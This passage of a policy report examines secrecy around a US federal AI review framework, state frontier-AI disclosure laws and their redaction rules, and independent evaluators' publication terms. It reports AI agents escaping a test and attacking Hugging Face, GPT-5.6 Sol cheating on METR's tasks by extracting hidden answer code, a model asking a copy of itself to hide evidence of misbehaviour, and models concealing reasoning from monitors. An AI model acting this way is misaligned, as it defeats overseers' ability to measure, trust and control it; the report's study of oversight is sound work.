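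Voluntary announcements can also be misleading. Suppose officials review ten models and find problems with three. If developers announce only the good reviews, the public will hear about seven successes and no failures. If the government listed every model it reviewed once the model was on sale, even if it published nothing else, a company could no longer hide a bad review by pretending there had been none.

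Protect Democracy describes the framework as applying to models whose code the developer doesn't release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open models. Many more companies and research groups would then need to know the rules.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress, who are writing their own rules for advanced AI, need the full text to tell whether a new law would fill a gap or repeat what the agencies already do.

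### The freedom-of-information suit

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), federal agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it first asked for the complete text of the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority.

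Its requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse launched in July to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse is in effect a large coordinated disclosure programme, but the White House hadn't named the participating companies or published the terms on which they joined.

Protect Democracy asked for a fast response because developers release new models every few weeks, and each release could involve another secret review. ONCD replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because it had limited resources. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies.

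By mid-September, the government had produced 132 pages. They were almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

That same month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government about the key documents and narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October, ONCD nevertheless sent a letter on behalf of all four agencies refusing to release them, with an index describing each withheld record. The Information reported the refusal on 2 November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026),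 a blog post that examines the letter and the index, the agencies withheld all 60 pages in full.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

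The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. The claim about internal deliberations also looks weak, because the framework is finished and officials have discussed it with companies. A court could still accept either claim after reading the document. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on either claim by 6 November.

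The agencies also said they couldn't separate out any part of the seven pages for release. Yet the government had published the framework's basic design in the executive order, including the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners. At least the passages that repeat the order should be safe to release.

Even the index contains some new information. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were selecting organisations for early access before they had finished the written rules. The date also fits the partial return of Mythos 5, although Bot Mutiny doesn't identify the models in the messages.

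### Secret rules, secret benchmarks and secret results

Critics and defenders of the review often argue about different things because "the framework" can mean the review's rules, the classified tests, or the findings about a particular model. Protect Democracy wants the text of the framework, the terms and identities of the participants, and the criteria for giving organisations access to models. It says it isn't asking for classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even if its suit succeeded completely, it wouldn't reveal how any model performed.

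| Material | What it contains | Who sees it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | How reviews work and how officials choose partners | Agencies and selected companies | Low |
| Benchmarks | Test tasks, scoring and the threshold for a covered model | Agencies, and developers in part | High |
| Results | What a particular model did | Agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | Depends on the detail and on whether a repair exists |

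The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmarks. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the benchmarks would also spoil them as tests, as it would any benchmark.

Whether to publish the threshold for a covered model is harder to decide. The EU can publish its threshold because it is an amount of computing power. An American threshold based on classified test scores would mean little to outsiders without the test, and could help a developer tune a model to score just below it. But the government could describe the threshold in words, for instance by saying that a model is covered if it can attack a defended company network without human help. A developer could then judge whether to ask for a review.

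Keeping the rules secret is much harder to justify, since they would help an attacker very little. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The White House has argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. That possibility is a reason to redact any passages describing such tests.

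Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework is still evolving. Agencies often publish rules and then revise them, so this is a reason to mark the document as provisional rather than withhold it. The argument would be stronger if the framework had been a draft being prepared for comment, but the government had already begun applying it to new models.

Each model needs a separate decision about whether to publish its results. The main argument for withholding them is that the government needs an early warning. If officials discover that a model can break into a type of system that federal agencies use, they have up to 30 days to repair those systems before the trusted partners get access to the model. A public announcement during that time could prompt attackers to look for the same weakness with the tools they already have.

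That argument gets weaker once the model is on sale and agencies have had time to make repairs. Attackers can then explore the model themselves, while customers still don't know what the government found. Londoño points out in Homeland Security News Wire that customers also need an outside evaluation when something goes wrong, to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in how they installed it. A short verdict would help with this without revealing the benchmark.

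### Favouritism and rules that companies can't read

Early access to a powerful model is valuable. A trusted partner can find and repair weaknesses weeks before its competitors, and a security company can build a product around what it learns. If officials don't publish their criteria, a company they reject can't tell whether they rejected it for poor security or for having the wrong political connections.

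Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and has retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. This history justifies suspicion, but it doesn't prove that officials chose any partner improperly. The government has withheld the documents that could show whether they did.

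The government has a legitimate reason to withhold some of the names. It says the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and a competitor could use such a list to poach customers. But the government could publish the selection criteria without naming any customers. It could also publish how many organisations applied and how many it accepted, broken down by industry.

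Critics also say that companies can't comply with rules they haven't read. Some companies have seen the framework, and compliance is formally voluntary. But after the Fable suspension, developers know that the government can force a model off the market within hours. A start-up with a capable new model therefore has good reason to want to know what officials expect, but it is less likely than OpenAI to be invited to find out.

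Independent evaluators have a similar problem, which Protect Democracy's complaint illustrates with an attack in July. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Evaluators can't tell whether the government's review checks for that kind of behaviour, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed reports on the attack within about six weeks. An account of a past incident is easier to publish than a live security test, but the reports show that investigators can explain a serious failure quickly.

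### The White House Accord and the end of 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, including measures to stop its models from hacking other systems, and to create a team to check that the controls work. The companies also accepted audits and outside evaluations.

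The White House added deadlines after meeting the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

CNA's report mentions no deadline for publishing an auditor's findings or giving them to the government. The board committee would presumably need to see the findings to do its job, but the company could then decide who else reads them, and customers might learn only that an auditor exists.

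CAISI, the body with the most experience of publishing such findings, had lost much of its independence by then. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

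Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry, which would be harder to detect without published reports.

Congress may be able to obtain more information in 2027. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November's elections, and many incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's links with the industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committees can demand documents and hear classified evidence in private, so they could examine the framework and a sample of results without making either public. By the start of December, Democratic leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI or leave the work to existing committees.

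## State laws that require publication with redactions

The federal review does not require anyone to disclose anything to the public. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. But under all three laws, the developer writes the summary, decides what to redact and largely chooses which tests to run.

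California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and a California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with text closer to California's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026.

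| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Report at each release due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 (unclear) |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
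| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

It is unclear when Illinois will start requiring release reports. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but gives no separate date for release reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start date for those reports too. The difference may matter little in practice, because a company that sells the same model in California already has to publish a report there.

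### Which models and which dangers

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the amount of computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish test results. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.

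The assessments concern "catastrophic risk". GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a legislation tracker's copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

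This definition leaves out some findings that most people would find alarming. Suppose a jailbroken model can guide a beginner through an attack on a power company that would do $2 billion of damage. The damage is large enough to qualify, but a person is directing the attack, and the definition covers expert help only with weapons, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report the finding as a catastrophic risk. It might still have to describe the test among the "other steps" it took under its framework, if the framework covered such attacks.

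The definition also excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the model with a search engine or a textbook, as human uplift studies do, to determine whether the model's answers count.

### Describing a test without having to run one

Each of the three laws requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but none lists tests that the developer must run. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its review of the assessments before release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, because the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects.

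A framework with no tests would probably break these laws, because the company has to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities. But the laws don't specify a minimum number of tests or how hard the testers must try. A company that promises a particular test in its framework can be penalized for not running it, so companies have a reason to promise less.

Suppose one company promises to test whether each new model, with its safeguards removed, can help with biological weapons. A rival promises to run that test only on models that use at least four times as much computing power as its last one. Both then release a model that uses twice as much as their last. The first company has to run the test and publish a summary of the result. The second can truthfully report that its framework didn't require the test, and that report doesn't show whether its model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act, by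 contrast, requires evaluation whether or not a company has promised it.

The duty to publish is also limited to assessments the developer conducts under its framework. It doesn't clearly cover an experiment an employee runs out of curiosity, or a government institute's test that plays no part in the company's own assessment. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but that clause doesn't require their findings. OpenAI's system card for o1 acknowledged the American and British institutes' tests without including the results. A similar card could satisfy the clause today if the company's own framework didn't rely on those results.

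Even this limited disclosure has some use. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, the public learned of the omission from the press. A developer that must describe outside involvement on release day can't easily present a model with no outside testing as thoroughly checked.

### When the report is due

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Customers of o1 waited 13 days after release for the institutes' report. Under these laws, they would have had at least the developer's summary on the day of release.

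Under California's SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a release to a few dozen companies counts. If the federal review's trusted partners get a model early, the law would require the report by that day, unless they receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency or where federal law overrides it.

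If a developer abandons a model after a very bad test result, it doesn't have to publish the result, because it never deployed the model. The EU's rules have the same gap. If somebody finds a flaw after release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, none of the three laws requires a new report until the developer releases a substantially modified version. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

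### What goes only to the state

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments. They normally send summaries of these assessments every three months to the California Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, or the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, but in New York the office has to agree.

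These summaries could contain the most worrying findings, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Officials must keep the summaries confidential and limit access to staff who need or are authorised to see them.

Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and any theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Most adverse findings from evaluations therefore don't count as incidents, and the state may learn of them only by reading the developer's website.

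All three states exempt the incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. A federal agency that refuses a FOIA request has to show that an exemption covers the particular record, and usually has to release the rest of the record, but a California state office can withhold these reports in full because of the type of document they are. The California legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is persuasive for a report received during an attack, but less so for one from five years ago.

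New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in California's law is correct. Someone requesting the reports in New York could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, although a court might well conclude that the legislature's intention was clear.

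The public may eventually learn something from yearly state reports, which give anonymised and combined information about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services sends its report to the legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state reports will show how often things went wrong in use, but no state has to count adverse test results, missing release reports or redactions, so the reports need not reveal whether developers publish what they should.

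### The redaction rule

The three laws have nearly identical redaction clauses. A developer publishing a framework or a release report may make redactions "necessary" to protect one of four interests or to comply with federal or state law. The laws contain no examples, so the second and third columns of this table are an interpretation.

| Ground | What a developer could probably remove | What it would struggle to justify removing |
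|---|---|---|
| The developer's trade secrets | Training methods, custom test software | A score that any customer could reproduce |
| The developer's cybersecurity | How it protects the model's parameters from theft | A flaw that affects only its customers |
| Public safety | Attack prompts, laboratory instructions | The fact that a safeguard failed and now works |
| US national security | Details that reveal how agencies detect attacks | Results on a public set of questions |
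| Federal or state law | Classified results from a government test | Results that only a private contract keeps secret |

The permitted reasons for redaction don't include embarrassment, lost sales or "confidential business information", which the EU's rules protect and which is a wider category than trade secrets. A developer can't lawfully remove a bad score just because a competitor would quote it.

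Redactions made for public safety are the hardest to police, because almost any detail of a dangerous-capability test could help someone cause harm. The word "necessary" should limit them. If removing an attack prompt is enough to protect the public, the developer doesn't need to remove the success rate as well. But the developer makes that judgement first, and the laws don't require an official to approve it before publication.

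The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. A reader might learn, for example, that two paragraphs on laboratory methods were removed for public safety. Outsiders can then see how much is missing and consider whether the reason is plausible. But the developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If revealing that a passage on a certain pathogen exists would itself be dangerous, the developer can describe the redaction vaguely or not at all.

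The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. A company that sells a model for seven years could therefore delete the unredacted version of its original release report while customers are still using the model. Illinois avoids this problem for audit reports, which the developer must keep for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but not for release reports.

Neither California nor New York gives anyone an express right to inspect the full text. Each state's attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but developers don't have to send it to the state routinely. The public can't get it through a records request because the attorney general's office has no copy. In the EU, by contrast, officials see far more than the public does.

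### A summary can hide more than a redaction

The redaction rule applies to what a developer removes from a document. But the laws require only "summaries" of the assessments and their results, and a writer who leaves something out of a summary hasn't redacted anything. Consider two invented passages about the same test:

- "Without safeguards, the model completed 31% of the tasks in our biology test, against 12% for its predecessor. We removed a description of the tasks to protect public safety."
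- "We tested the model's biological capabilities and concluded that the risk was acceptable."

The first developer discloses an increase and a redaction, justifies the redaction and must keep the missing text for five years. The second does none of this, and its report looks cleaner. An attorney general could argue that a single sentence doesn't adequately summarise "the results", but the laws set no minimum level of detail and don't require a score, a comparison with an older model or a statement of which threshold the developer applied.

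Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. This would help a researcher compare many reports, but it wouldn't supply a number that the developer had left out of all of them.

### GPT-6 Astra's system card

Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate report, so OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra can show what the law adds. The card is dated the day OpenAI began to release the model, which fits the deadline.

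The card included the outside finding on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. That finding is much closer to the law's definition of catastrophic risk than the power company example, because the model attacked without a person directing it. The tests don't show that a real attack would do $1 billion of damage, but they concern the kind of behaviour the definition covers.

SB 53 would let OpenAI redact details of such a test that could help an attacker, such as the exact steps by which the model compromised a piece of software. OpenAI would find it harder to justify redacting the fact that the attacks happened, or how often, because the rate is of little use to an attacker and customers need it to decide how closely to supervise the model. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to include the finding if UK AISI's tests were not part of an assessment under OpenAI's framework. The disclosure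 is therefore evidence that a company can publish an adverse result on time, but it doesn't prove that the law made OpenAI do so.

OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out. SB 53 doesn't require an announcement to be balanced, but it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A prosecutor would probably find it hard to show that this announcement was misleading, since the favourable figure it cited came from a real test and the outside findings were public the same day.

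Outsiders can check whether a report exists, whether it appeared on time and whether it covers each item on California's list, but not whether the summary fairly describes the full assessment, which is the most important question. New York's duties begin in 2027 and Illinois's first audits in 2028, so of the three laws, only California's SB 53 has any record of compliance during 2026.

### Auditors' reports

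From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the redaction clause, and the auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

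The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the same redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. An adverse audit finding should therefore reach the public, though perhaps many months after the release it concerns.

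The developer can also redact the auditor's report on its redactions. If the agency or the attorney general asks for the report, the Illinois General Assembly's text entitles them only to a version "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from the public-records law, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The same clause exempts any of the auditor's notes and working papers that the state receives.

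California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. The first, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its standards and methods, and on changes to its funding or governance that could affect its independence. The organisation may redact this report on much the same grounds as a developer, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Redactions could also protect its clients' trade secrets, because the clause isn't limited to the organisation's own.

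This yearly report would help a company choose a competent auditor, but it doesn't have to include any findings about a model. The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors of AI systems more generally. According to its official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers from 2029. The auditor must give a signed report to the company it audited. The digest doesn't mention any duty to publish that report, though the law does provide for a public register and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.

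### Can penalties keep developers honest?

The developer is the first to decide what the public may see, and critics can fairly object that it may have something to hide. However, all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This prohibition also covers redactions, because the justification for a redaction is itself a statement. A company that claims it removed a passage for public safety could break the law if the passage contained only an embarrassing score. An unnecessary redaction could also make the whole report non-compliant, which carries a separate penalty.

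However, the penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If publishing an adverse finding would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, then even a company certain to be caught would save money by hiding it, unless a court counted more than twenty violations in California or the scandal drove customers away. The EU's maximum fines are far higher.

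The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, although smaller developers of frontier models may not make false statements either. A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That protects an honest company whose test later turns out to be wrong, but it also gives a less honest one a defence for an optimistic summary.

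Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and first has to suspect that something is wrong. An employee who has read the full assessment is the person most likely to know. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. That protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws.

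The reply is therefore weaker against a vague summary that contains no lie than against an outright lie that an employee knows about. New York could address vague summaries without a new statute, because the New York State Senate's text lets the state office consider further publication requirements. The state could require developers to list each threshold in their framework, with the date of the test and whether the model crossed it. A developer could still redact a dangerous detail, but would have to leave a visible gap and explain it.

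## Independent evaluators: publication rights, redaction checks and reporting standards

From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to read what a developer has redacted. Most private evaluators have no such right and see only what a developer agrees to show them. A contract determines how much they can tell the public. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit, describes the terms of its contracts in its reports, so they are unusually well documented. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to work with METR or to let it publish.

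### What the contract controls

An evaluator usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before it gets early access to a model. The agreement covers confidential information and often gives the developer a right to read the evaluator's report before publication. If the developer may only remove secrets, the evaluator can still tell the public that a safeguard failed. A developer whose approval is required, however, can block the report or delay it until after the model is on sale.

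In its 2025 answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish without its approval. Pre-release results were covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report went into its system cards, although it showed evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them.

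An evaluator could therefore repeat its tests after release and publish those results instead. But customers would already be using the model, and the evaluator couldn't repeat a test that depended on internal documents or on a version of the model without safeguards.

The other answers are less informative. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected four publication arrangements, ranging from publication without approval to reports that the company could redact. It declined to name its evaluators and wrote that it "intended" to share its model with them, so outsiders can't check which terms each evaluator received. xAI had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before release, so it had no terms to report.

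Payment can also influence an evaluator. OpenAI told the institute that it had paid some private consultants, but that their pay didn't depend on their findings. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could probably pay for its own computing, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

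A developer may also be able to leave an evaluation before anyone publishes the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company with an alarming result could have left, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

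### Checking what Anthropic redacted

Readers can see that a developer has removed a passage, but they cannot tell whether it contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions can tell the public which it was. METR first did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

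According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff saw the report with and without redactions, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. They also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, but METR can't publish the answers.

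METR attested that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, and that the removed passages matched the stated reasons of preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It thought Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's. METR said the only redactions that affected its assessment concerned how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a general description of this missing information to the public version.

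The checklist led to a more important correction. Developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but training that rewards or penalises this reasoning may teach the model to conceal its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only compared the two versions of the report would have missed this.

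METR couldn't check everything. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computation.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the market for weeks when METR finished. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The distinction would matter under the state laws, which allow redactions for trade secrets but not for every commercial interest. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

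METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared only in private messages. Like the state redaction rules, the redaction check therefore doesn't catch information that was left out rather than redacted.

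METR made some of that information public itself. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR disclosed this in its review and added that it now considered undetected problems in the report's other experiments slightly more likely.

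METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the draft it received from Anthropic on 11 February and one of the revised draft of 3 March, and recommends that readers use the first review. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have known less about the weaknesses in Anthropic's original argument.

Anthropic had a general right to veto these reviews. It used its publication review only to have one minor point reworded, because the original wording revealed too much about how training had changed between models. It also let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use quietly because people would have asked what happened to the review.

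In a third, more critical review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

The three reviews are good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism of its reasoning. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all of them, so they don't show whether Anthropic would let METR publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to sell.

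### Three time horizons for one model

Even a published score can mislead if readers don't know how the evaluator calculated it. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time people need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

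Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
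| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why it matters how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts can therefore put the 50% horizon below, at or above that task length.

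In the real test, discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate.

A rule that required only "the score" would have let a developer quote the highest figure to advertise Sol to programmers, or the lowest to argue that it was no great advance. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. For a customer, the most useful finding is probably the high rate of cheating, which doesn't appear in any of the three figures.

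OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

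METR had included the same note about approval in its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the condition was not a response to Sol's cheating. OpenAI also approved a post that described its model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A developer's right to approve a report doesn't necessarily make the report favourable, but the public can't tell how many reports a developer has refused to approve.

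### An outside inquiry within weeks

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside investigators examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

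*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out its terms in detail. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach and how the company planned to prevent another. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's systems would have wanted to know about all three.

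The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, working from about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. They pointed out the limits of this material in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, and their own checks suggested that these covered over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A report based only on the planned two-day visit and the company's selection could have been much less reliable, even without any redactions.

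The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that investigators should be able to run all the models in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour. The inquiry therefore did not meet METR's own recommendations, though OpenAI had a sensible security reason for the restriction.

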